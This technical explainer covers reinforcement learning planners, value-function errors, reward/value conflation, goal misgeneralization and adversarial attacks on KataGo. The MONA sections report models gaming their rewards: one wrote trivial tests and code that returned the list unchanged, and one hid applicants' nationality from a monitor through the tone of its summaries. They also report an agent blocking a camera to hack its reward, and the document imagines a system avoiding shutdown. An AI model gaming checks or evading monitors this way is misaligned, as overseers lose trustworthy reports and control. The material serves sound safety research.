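- The *common state* has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to move on from it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise remains where it is.
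- The *instrumental goal* has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move to the terminal goal, and the move always succeeds.
- The *terminal goal* has a large reward, M. The next step always takes the agent back to the common state.

The agent aims to maximize its average reward per step over an unlimited run, so the best policy is always to move. If M is 20 and ε is 1/50, the agent spends an average of 50 steps in the common state and one in each of the others. A round trip therefore takes 52 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.37 per step. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

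Suppose the agent trains on a proxy reward that equals the true reward except at the instrumental goal, where it is 1 instead of −1. A round trip earns 21 in proxy reward, or about 0.40 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step. The proxy reward is still twenty times as high at the terminal goal, but the agent can spend at most one step in 52 there, while it can spend every step at the instrumental goal. With these numbers, any proxy reward above about 0.39 at the instrumental goal has the same result.

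Marklund and colleagues define conflation for any environment. A proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

for some c above 0, some k, and some β above 0 and up to 1. Here r is the true reward and V* is the optimal value function. The constants c and k are there because rescaling or shifting a reward doesn't change which policy is best. The number β is the *degree of conflation*. When it is close to 0, the proxy is almost the true reward, and when it is 1, the proxy is the value function. The task has no end and no discount, so V* measures the total amount by which future rewards exceed the average.

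| M = 20, ε = 1/50 | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value, compared with the common state | 0 | 18.3 | 19.6 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 20 |

The instrumental goal has the lowest reward of the three states and nearly the highest value. The proxy in the table has a degree of conflation of about 0.10, and 0.07 would have been enough to keep the agent at the instrumental goal. The threshold is roughly 1/M + ε, so it shrinks towards zero as the terminal reward grows and the wait in the common state lengthens. The paper's main theorem is that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, some large enough M and small enough ε make every policy that maximises the proxy earn −1 per step.

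The value function is correct, and a planner that uses it properly does well. One such planner looks one step ahead, using the true reward and V* as its tail value. At the instrumental goal, staying and moving both give a reward of −1, but moving leads to a state whose value is 1.4 higher, so the planner moves. In the common state, moving offers a one-in-fifty chance of gaining 18.3 and staying offers no gain, so it moves there too. It therefore follows the best policy, even though its lookahead from the common state never reaches the reward of 20.

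### How preference learning can return value

Careless reward shaping can cause conflation, but Marklund and colleagues focus on reward functions that a network learns from people's choices, where it can arise unintentionally. Suppose an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, a helpful assistant would look for healthier ice cream.

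In the standard method, people watch two short clips of behaviour and choose the better one. Researchers then fit a reward function to these choices, assuming that people tend to choose the clip with the higher total reward. But people also consider what is likely to happen after a clip ends. Marklund and colleagues model this by assuming that people score a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its last state, which is the plan score without a discount. The standard method leaves out the value of the last state, so it has to account for that value's effect on people's choices by changing the fitted rewards.

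The effect is easiest to see when each clip is a single step and both clips start from the same state. The reward of the starting state cancels out, so the person's choice depends only on which of the two next states has the higher value. The method attributes that difference to reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which makes the degree of conflation 1.

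In the three-state example, such a reward leads to the worst policy whenever M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.02 when ε is 1/50. With M at 20, staying at the instrumental goal earns 18.3 per step in learned reward, measured from the common state, and a round trip earns about 0.7. Longer clips contain more of the true reward, so the method learns a mixture of reward and value. This may not prevent the failure, because a small share of value can be enough to cause it.

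### Where conflation does damage

Two properties of the environment make the example so sensitive. Some states have high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average. If the agent could return to the terminal goal at every step, a modest bonus for the instrumental goal would do no harm.

Marklund and colleagues proved their theorem about slight conflation only for the three-state example. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. Their evidence from larger environments consists of cases that look similar.

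In a 2018 study, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent must use a ladder to reach a key that completes the level. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect that reward only once, but nothing limits its time on the ladder. The trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in the conference version of their paper, point out that a video of the run shows a high learned reward as the agent moves up the ladder, which suggests conflation. This evidence comes from one game, and they did not measure how closely the learned reward matched the value function.

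They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward function learned from therapists' transcripts might reward each short success. A cured patient stops coming, so the system could get more reward from endless short successes than from a cure. Similarly, if people want a system to shut down and its reward function rewards steps towards shutdown, the system may stay on so that it can keep taking those steps.

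Some learned rewards depend on the future without having this effect. The *advantage* of an action is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one, as is Sun and colleagues' reshaped reward when its estimate is perfect. The agent therefore gains no reward by lingering in a valuable state. According to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and colleagues noted in 2024 that using the exact advantage function as a reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. But when the learned reward only approximated the advantage, their agents did poorly in a set of tasks.

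### Keys and chests

An agent can also treat a means as an end even when its reward function is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had the reverse ratio.

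In the test mazes, the agent took detours to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half the keys. The detours lowered its discounted return. Occasionally it tried to pick up the keys shown in its inventory, in the corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode on that instead of opening the remaining chests.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys because keys gave it more frequent feedback than chests and were correlated with reward during training. A high value for keys was also roughly right in training, where almost every key could open another chest, but in a maze with more keys than chests, the extra keys are worth nothing.

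This agent learned a policy directly, with the help of a critic, and had no planner. Langosco and colleagues inferred its goal in these mazes from behaviour alone, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the critic overvalued keys or the policy had developed the habit of collecting them by itself. They examined the policy and critic separately only in another game, CoinRun.

### Why a one-step optimiser can use a value-like reward

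In the three-state example, conflating value with reward causes harm because the agent optimises over a long run. If preference learning returned V* as the reward, an agent that optimised only the reward of the next state would still follow the best policy, because it would make the same comparisons as the one-step planner with V* as its tail.

An agent that optimises the next two rewards and replans at every step gets stuck at the instrumental goal. If it moves now, it is back in the common state a step later, for a total of 19.6 + 0 = 19.6, whereas staying for one step and then moving gives 18.3 + 19.6 = 37.9. It therefore stays, but it faces the same choice at the next step and stays again, so it never moves.

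The training method MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", relies on this difference. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed it at Google DeepMind to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focused mainly on hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor and later exploiting its absence.

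Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

r(s, a) + expected v(s′)

where v is the sum of the rewards that the agent itself will go on to earn. MONA replaces the second term:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person, a model or a research team. The result has the form of a plan score with a horizon of one step and the overseer's judgement as the tail value. The training code cuts each recorded run into single steps, so a reward never reinforces actions from earlier steps.

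In *MONA*, a blog post about the method of the same name, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish between foresight from optimisation and foresight from the reward. Optimisation can find any sequence of actions that ends in a high score, including one that nobody would understand. Foresight from the reward is limited to what the overseer expects to be useful.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent gains nothing in training by influencing later states or rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action. They also show that, by the Bellman equation, the agent learns an optimal policy if the approval equals the optimal value of the next state. If the approval is instead the value function of a human expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert in every state, while a perfect imitator would only equal the expert.

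### The MONA experiments

Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for passing the tests also reinforced how the model wrote the tests.

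After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write useless tests. Asked for a function to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a function that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

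In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. In this artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

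The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 and rarely triggered the monitor. It had learned to pass on the nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the agent's score fell sharply. MONA's score stayed close to 0.4 either way.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is the closest to the three-state example because its approval signal is a value function. An agent on a 4×4 grid earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. Farquhar and colleagues computed the value function of a policy that behaves as intended, used it as the approval signal, and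 varied the number of steps over which the agent optimised. The agent did what the designers wanted with a horizon of one step, but it increasingly blocked the camera as the horizon grew.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the figures from the released data for a version with neural networks. The ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked the reward and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training removed this behavior. MONA can therefore make an agent unlearn the hack as well as keep it from discovering the hack.

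The safe horizon depends on how many steps it takes to block the camera. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the view, it could optimise further ahead without learning to block it. A designer who doesn't know what hacks are possible has to guess how short the horizon should be.

The researchers built all three environments to make hacking profitable and easy to detect. The results show that MONA can prevent such hacks, but they don't show how often the hacks would arise in ordinary training.

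### What the short horizon costs

A MONA agent usually earns less training reward than an ordinary agent because it doesn't optimise the total. That is an advantage only if the reward is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a blunder, so an overseer would not have approved of it and MONA would have had difficulty learning it. In 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and proposed it for much more capable ones, whose hacks people might fail to notice.

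They also describe a compromise, in which the agent optimises its rewards over M steps plus a single approval value at the end. This is the same plan score, with approval as the tail value. A longer horizon usually means higher reward and more risk, but not always. In one of their small examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

MONA removes the reward for carrying out a long hack, but an agent might still carry one out. Each step of the hack might happen to look good to the overseer. The agent might also have acquired goals of its own, and choose an action now that commits it to pursuing them later.

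### When the overseer is wrong

A one-step optimiser depends heavily on the overseer because it has no later rewards to correct a bad judgement. In the three-state example, the terminal goal is worth only 1.4 more than the instrumental goal. If the overseer overrated the instrumental goal by slightly more than that, which is about 8% of the instrumental goal's advantage over the common state, a one-step agent would stay there forever. MONA stops an agent from adding up correct values too many times, but it doesn't protect against an overseer who ranks the states in the wrong order.

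The Camera Dropbox results show some tolerance for random errors in the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but they could still find one at which it did well without hacking. With very noisy approval, however, it hacked more than an agent that received no approval.

A reader of the blog post asked whether the agent would learn actions that impress its judges but accomplish nothing. Shah gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table, whose overseer might carelessly approve a click on the "Menu" link. At the next step, the overseer can see what happened and approve going back, so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless. He was discussing fairly weak systems, and his answer covers mistakes that the overseer soon notices, but not a misjudgement that the overseer makes every time.

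Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. They argue that people can detect and prevent such hacks more easily than multi-step ones, provided designers keep each step small enough to evaluate.

Checking the overseer's judgement against results can bring the long hacks back, even though it seems an obvious remedy. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues computed an approval score by giving the summary to a frozen copy of the model and recording whether the copy made the correct decision. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because tone influenced the copy. At the extreme, if the overseer waits for the final reward and passes it back to each step, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

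MONA has limited implications for agents such as MuZero. Their plan scores look similar to MONA's, but their value functions learn from outcomes, which MONA excludes from its approval signal. A short lookahead is therefore not a safeguard by itself. If a hack earned high returns in training, a critic that learned from those returns will assign a high value to the hack's first step, and a one-step planner will take it.

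Heath tested what happens when a learned model replaces the ideal overseer in Camera Dropbox. He trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and he ran most settings only once. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole has little opportunity to block a camera first, so the absence of hacking may reflect incompetence more than good oversight.

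## How an error beyond the horizon shapes long-range behaviour

Errors in a value function can also do damage. The planner uses the function at every step, so a single wrong estimate can misdirect the agent for as long as it runs.

### A limit on the damage

Suppose the world model is exact and the planner always finds the best-scoring plan, so that only the value function can be wrong. Let ε be the largest tail error in any state, in either direction. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* proves that the agent's return then falls short of the best possible return by at most

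2γ^H ε / (1 − γ^H)

The plan score multiplies the tail value by γ^H, so a tail error can change a plan's score by at most γ^H ε. The best plan may score too low by that amount, and a worse plan too high. The planner can therefore pick a plan that is worse by up to 2γ^H ε, even if the agent acts perfectly from step H onwards. But the agent plans again after H steps with the same value function, and can lose the same amount again. This second loss comes H steps later, so it is discounted by γ^H relative to the first. Together, the losses can total 2γ^H ε (1 + γ^H + γ^(2H) + …), a geometric series that sums to the expression above.

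This proof assumes that the agent carries out all H steps of its plan before replanning. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) makes the same assumption in a more general proof, with simplicity as the stated reason. But model predictive control and MuZero replan after every step, and the limit is higher for them.

Bertsekas points out that an H-step lookahead is equivalent to a one-step lookahead with a better value function, namely the one that H−1 further steps of planning would produce. The error of that function is at most γ^(H−1) ε. For a one-step lookahead the limit is 2γε/(1−γ), and putting the smaller error into it gives 2γ^H ε/(1−γ). With γ at 0.99 and ε at 1, the two limits are:

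| H | Agent carries out the whole plan | Agent replans at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 198 |
| 5 | 38.8 | 190 |
| 50 | 3.06 | 121 |

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so a limit above 100 rules nothing out. An agent that replans at every step must look 69 steps ahead for its limit to drop below 100.

A toll road example shows that the higher limit reflects losses that can actually occur, rather than just a weakness in the proof. At each junction, an agent can leave by a free exit or pay 1.80 to drive on to the next junction. Nothing else earns or costs anything, so it should leave at once. Suppose the agent looks five steps ahead, and V wrongly assigns +1 to the first four steps of every exit road and −1 to the fifth, when all of them are worth 0. Leaving now takes the agent to the fifth step of an exit road, which scores −0.951. Paying one toll and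 leaving at the next junction takes it only to the fourth step, which scores −1.80 + 0.951 = −0.849. The agent therefore pays, but it faces the same comparison at every junction, so it keeps paying forever and loses 1.80/(1−0.99) = 180, far more than 38.8. If it had carried out its first plan in full, it would have lost only 1.80.

Both limits describe the worst case, and many errors do much less harm. Bertsekas notes that if there are finitely many states and actions and γ is below 1, a long enough lookahead with an exact model makes the agent optimal, however bad its tail values are. He also shows that in smooth control problems, when the error in the terminal cost is small, the loss shrinks roughly with the square of that error.

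For example, take a state x whose next value is 2x + u, where u is the control, with a cost of x² + u² per step and no discount. The lowest possible total cost is 4.24x². A one-step controller with a terminal cost of 5.24x², which is 24% too high, has a total cost of 4.26x², only 0.5% above the minimum. Underestimates can be much worse. With a terminal cost of x² or less, the control is too weak to return the state to zero.

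### When a longer lookahead makes things worse

So far, looking further ahead has only lowered the limit. That changes when the world model has errors of its own. Sikchi and colleagues add two quantities to the analysis. One is ε_m, the most by which the model can misjudge the probability of any event at the next step. The other is ε_p, the most by which the planner's chosen plan can fall short of the best score. For an agent that carries out its whole plan, their limit is

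2/(1 − γ^H) · [C + ε_p/2 + γ^H ε]

where C is the most that model errors can change a plan's score. These errors build up during the lookahead. After t simulated steps, the model's probabilities may be off by t times ε_m, so the planner reads the tail value at the least reliable state of the whole plan.

If rewards lie between 0 and R, and values between 0 and R/(1−γ), the formula for C simplifies to (1 − γ^H)·A, where A = γ ε_m R/(1−γ)². For an agent that replans at every step, the limit becomes

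2/(1 − γ) · [γ^H ε + (1 − γ^H) A + ε_p/2]

The first two terms in the bracket are a weighted average of ε, the value function's error, and A, the most that model errors could distort a return over an unlimited future. A longer lookahead moves weight from ε to A, so it lowers the limit only if ε is larger than A.

Suppose the model's error is at most 0.001 at each step, γ is 0.99 and R is 1, so A is 9.9. If ε is 1, extending the lookahead from one step to fifty raises the weighted average from 1.1 to 4.5. If ε is 20, the same change lowers it from 19.9 to 16.0.

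The planner's shortfall, ε_p, is also likely to grow with H. With four possible actions, there are 1,024 five-step sequences and more than a million ten-step sequences, so a search with a fixed budget examines a much smaller share of the ten-step ones.

Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, derived a similar limit, in which the part due to model error grows with H and the part due to value function error shrinks. They note that designers rarely know either error and so cannot calculate the best horizon. Their controller takes a weighted average of the plan scores for every horizon from zero to H. A higher value of the parameter λ gives more weight to the model and less to the value function. They lower λ during training as the value function improves.

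Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, using deliberately wrong models. In one task, a cart had to swing a pole upright, but the controller's model made both the cart and the pole too light, so a planner that relied on it would push too weakly. They report that blending performed comparably to a controller with the true dynamics.

*Plan Online, Learn Offline* tested the opposite case, a correct model with a wrong value function. The researchers trained a value function on a simulated humanoid, then enlarged the humanoid's head. The planner's model included the new body, but the value function still reflected the old one. Longer lookahead recovered some of the lost performance, as the formula predicts when A is zero.

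### Which errors change a decision

The limits use the largest error in any state, but a planner only compares plans. If V is too high by the same amount k everywhere, every plan that ends in a tail value gains γ^H k and their ranking does not change. A value function that overrates every state by 1,000 can therefore produce perfect decisions, even though ε is 1,000 and the limits are too loose to be useful.

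Errors in V change the agent's choice only when they differ between the states it can reach at the end of its lookahead. If plan A is truly better than plan B by a margin m, the planner prefers B only if V's overestimate of B's end state exceeds its overestimate of A's by more than m/γ^H. Because the planner chooses the plan with the highest score, it also tends to favour states that V overestimates.

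A uniform error k matters when some plans finish the task within the lookahead. Those plans have no tail value, so their estimated returns don't include the extra γ^H k. If k is positive, the agent is biased towards leaving the task unfinished.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, studied the difference between the size of an error and its effect on decisions. They put the errors in the world model and gave the planner exact values, so their results apply to tail errors only by analogy. Their agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8×8 grid. Twelve numbers described the state, but only six affected the task, including the agent's position and whether it held the key. The rest included a colour and the position of a wandering object.

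One experiment varied which of the model's predicted numbers had noise added to them. Two of the resulting models had total prediction errors within 1% of each other. In one, the noise affected only irrelevant numbers, and the agent reached the goal 97% of the time, as often as with a perfect model. In the other, most of the noise affected relevant numbers, and the agent succeeded 37% of the time. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the relevant numbers.

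Small errors in the relevant numbers did no harm, because the planner rounded each position to the nearest cell. Success collapsed once the noise was large enough to put the agent in the wrong cell. Errors in these numbers also did more damage when the planner looked four steps ahead than when it looked one. This fits the formula above, since a longer lookahead can only add model error when the tail values are exact.

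A single wrong prediction in one learned model kept the agent from ever reaching the goal, although the model's average errors were small. The model's training data contained few examples of picking up the key. After a pickup, the model predicted 0.19 for whether the agent was carrying the key, and the simulated door opened only above 0.5, so no plan through the door could succeed in simulation.

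The grid is simple, and the researchers knew in advance which numbers mattered. They failed to estimate this from data, and neither measure of error reliably ranked the seven learned models. The study shows that total error can be a poor guide to decisions, but it doesn't show how to find the errors that matter in a large system.

### A fork, a corridor and a room

A small example shows how a tail error can determine behaviour over a long run. An agent stands at a fork, with discount factor γ = 0.9. One path is a corridor that gives a reward of 10 on the sixth step and ends the task. The other leads in one step to a room with no reward, where the agent can stay or step back to the fork. V is exact everywhere except in the room, where it is 9.5. The room's true value is 5.31, because the best the agent can do there is go back and take the corridor.

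From the fork, the corridor scores 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90 at every horizon, because V is exact along the corridor and the total is the same whether the reward falls inside the lookahead or in the tail. A plan that ends in the room collects no reward on the way and scores 9.5 × 0.9^H.

| H | Corridor, from the fork | Corridor, from the room | Any plan ending in the room | Choice at the fork | Choice in the room |
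|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.90 | 5.31 | 6.93 | Enter the room | Stay |
| 4 | 5.90 | 5.31 | 6.23 | Enter the room | Stay |
| 5 | 5.90 | 5.31 | 5.61 | Take the corridor | Stay |
| 6 | 5.90 | 5.31 | 5.05 | Take the corridor | Leave |

If the agent starts in the room, leaving and returning within the lookahead scores the same as staying throughout. In the table, we assume that the agent stays when there is a tie.

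With a horizon of four, the room scores only 0.33 higher than the alternative at the fork, but the agent loses its whole return by choosing it. Once inside, the agent makes the same comparison at every step. The estimated 9.5 is always four steps ahead, so the agent never finds out that it is not there.

With a horizon of five, the agent's behaviour depends on where it starts. An observer would conclude that it wants the reward at the end of the corridor if it started at the fork, but that it wants to be in the room if it started there. The reward, value function and planner are the same in both cases. To test whether the agent really prefers the room, an engineer could lengthen the lookahead by one step and see whether it leaves.

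Looking further ahead makes the agent harder to mislead, but no fixed horizon protects it against every error. At the fork, the agent heads for the room only if V assigns the room a value above 10 when H is 5, above 16.9 when H is 10 and above 48.6 when H is 20.

The agent stays in the room permanently only because its value function is frozen. Suppose it has a horizon of four and keeps learning. After each step, it replaces its estimate for the room with the observed reward plus 0.9 times the old estimate. The estimate falls from 9.5 to 8.55 and then to 7.70. Staying then scores 5.05 and leaving 5.31, so the agent leaves.

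### What tail errors look like over time

The room is an example of *staying put*, which happens when V overrates a state the agent can remain in. An agent with no tail value can also get stuck, as the robot arm did under the rod. In *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, a simulated humanoid earned more reward the higher it raised its body. With short lookahead alone, it quickly sat up but could not find the longer sequence of movements needed to stand.

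In *endless postponement*, the agent could finish at any time but always prefers to finish later. The toll road is one example. In a simpler one, an agent can take a reward of 10 and end the task, or wait. V is 14 for the waiting state, although that state is worth only 10. With γ at 0.9 and a horizon of three, waiting scores 14 × 0.9³ = 10.2, so the agent waits at every step. With a horizon of four, waiting scores 9.2 and the agent takes the reward.

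A *detour* delays the agent, but it still reaches its destination. Suppose the room pushes the agent back to the fork after one step and then locks. An agent that looks one step ahead still enters, because the room's tail value is 8.55. It then takes the corridor and earns 4.78 instead of 5.90. An agent that looks two steps ahead foresees its return to the fork and does not enter. An agent can also take a detour because it underrates a state on the best route and goes around it.

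The remaining effect is *blindness to a late loss*, which the computer chess pioneer Hans Berliner called the horizon effect in 1973. Suppose a chess program looks four moves ahead and evaluates the final position by counting pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a bishop worth 3. Its bishop is trapped and will be captured on the fourth move. If the program offers a pawn that its opponent must take first, the bishop will not be captured until the sixth move. The search now finds a loss of 1 instead of 3, so the program gives up the pawn. When the loss of the bishop is within four moves again, the program may give up another pawn, and so lose 5 points of material in total instead of 3.

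A chess program would gain nothing by delaying the loss of a trapped bishop if its evaluation already counted the bishop as lost, so the error lies in the value estimate at the end of the search. Programs commonly reduce the problem by searching further when captures are still pending. Searching further everywhere lets the program detect the loss earlier, but a slower trap can still lie beyond the horizon.

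### KataGo and the ring of stones

Researchers have measured how KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, fails to foresee late losses. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learns by playing against itself and searches with the exact rules of the game. Its value estimate is an estimate of its chance of winning. Each *visit* is one simulation in the search, so more visits mean more lookahead. A win counts the same however late it comes, so γ is effectively 1, which makes both limits on lost return infinite and therefore uninformative.

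In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict the copy's replies. It could run the network on any position but could not see its weights.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers added a rule that prevented this and trained another attacker against the defended version, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it.

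| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| With the passing rule | No search | 100% of 1,048 |
| With the passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| Without the passing rule | 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| Without the passing rule | 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| Without the passing rule | 10 million | 72% of 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness, not by playing Go well. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attacker's method from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

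For most of each lost game, KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence. That confidence often fell sharply only one move before the attacker captured the ring. KataGo's training reward was correct and its rules were exact, so the failure came from what its network had learned about positions.

The results do not show how much of the failure came from the value estimate. Without search, KataGo plays from its policy prior alone, so the 100% result reveals a fault in the prior. With search, it uses both the prior and the value estimate. The confident predictions show that the value estimate was badly wrong, but the prior may also have steered the search away from the danger.

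This differs from Berliner's example, in which the loss lay beyond a fixed search depth. Thousands of visits should be enough to find a capture two or three moves away, so KataGo probably missed it because its search gave those moves too few visits.

More search helped, but slowly. Increasing the number of visits from 4,096 to ten million, a factor of about 2,400, reduced the attacker's win rate from 97.3% to 72%. The second figure comes from only 50 games, so it could be off by about 12 percentage points in either direction.

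### Retraining and renewed attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games in positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker won less and less often, and in one test it won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the retrained networks. Using a slightly different version of the same attack, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

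Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and newly trained attackers beat all of them. The first defence was KataGo's continued retraining. A new ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a research summary by the nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the attack's win rate at 65,536 visits as 27%. Another attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits with a different strategy, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

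In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which used a larger, more oblong ring. It won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

The second defence alternated between training a defender and training an attacker for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games when the defender searched with 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. The defence therefore made some attacks much harder against a deeper search.

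The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. An attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits, so the type of network was not the only cause. The researchers suspect that self-play contributes, since a program trained that way plays only opponents with the same blind spots.

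In each case, retraining corrected the estimates for the attacks in the training data but not for slightly different attacks. Human players find the various rings about equally easy to defend against. Correcting a tail error in the states where someone has found it may leave the same error in similar states.

Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding attacks takes a lot of computing power. In their nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. They also suggest letting a defender keep learning while an attacker trains against it. In these experiments, every attacker had the advantage of practising against a defender that could not learn from its losses.

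## Why planning seeks out states that the value function overrates

In the Go experiments, an opponent searched for positions that KataGo misjudged. A planner can find such states without an opponent because it compares many plans and picks the one with the highest score. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the value function overrates the state where it ends, and the score alone doesn't show which.

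### How picking the best plan also picks errors

Suppose a planner compares several equally good plans. Each plan's score is its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The scores are right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the largest error. That plan's score is too high by an average of 1.5σ when there are 10 plans, 2.5σ when there are 100 and 3.2σ when there are 1,000. Decision analysts call this overestimation the optimizer's curse. If the only error comes from the value estimate V at the end of an H-step lookahead, σ is γ^H times the typical error in V, where γ is the discount factor.

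The overestimate is smaller when the plans' errors are correlated, because an error shared by all the plans doesn't change their ranking. Plans that end in similar states tend to get similar errors from the same network. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average overestimate is √(1−ρ) times what it would be with independent errors.

The overestimate also shrinks when the plans differ in true value, because a plan can then be chosen for being better. If the true values vary normally with standard deviation τ, and the estimation errors have standard deviation σ, the average overestimate is σ/√(σ²+τ²) times what it would be if all the plans were equally good.

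| Plans compared | Equal plans, independent errors | Equal plans, errors with correlation 0.75 | Real differences three times the size of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ | 0.8σ | 0.5σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 1.3σ | 0.8σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 1.6σ | 1.0σ |

Overestimating a plan's value doesn't always lead the planner to a worse choice. When the plans are equally good, it loses nothing whichever it picks. In the last column, a planner that compares 100 plans picks one whose true value is on average only 0.4σ below that of the best, and the true value of its choice keeps rising as it compares more.

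That reassuring result depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. If instead one plan in 10,000 would be a disaster but scores higher than any ordinary plan, a planner that draws 10 plans at random finds such a plan 0.1% of the time. With 1,000 plans it finds one 9.5% of the time, and with 100,000 it almost always does, so more search makes the outcome worse. The harm from selection therefore depends on whether the value function has errors far larger than its usual ones, and on whether the planner's search reaches them.

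### A critic that learns about a different policy

An agent that keeps learning can correct its overestimates, as the agent in the room did by staying there and observing that the room gave no reward. But Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *TD-M(PC)²* that this correction can fail in TD-MPC2, a leading system for simulated robot control that combines model predictive control with a bootstrapped critic.

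TD-MPC2 trains a policy alongside its critic and world model. The planner improves on that policy by sampling and scoring action sequences, and the robot carries out the planner's choices. The training data therefore come from the planner's actions. But the critic estimates the return of the learned policy, so it bootstraps from its own estimate for the action the policy would take next. The planner may never have tried that action in that state.

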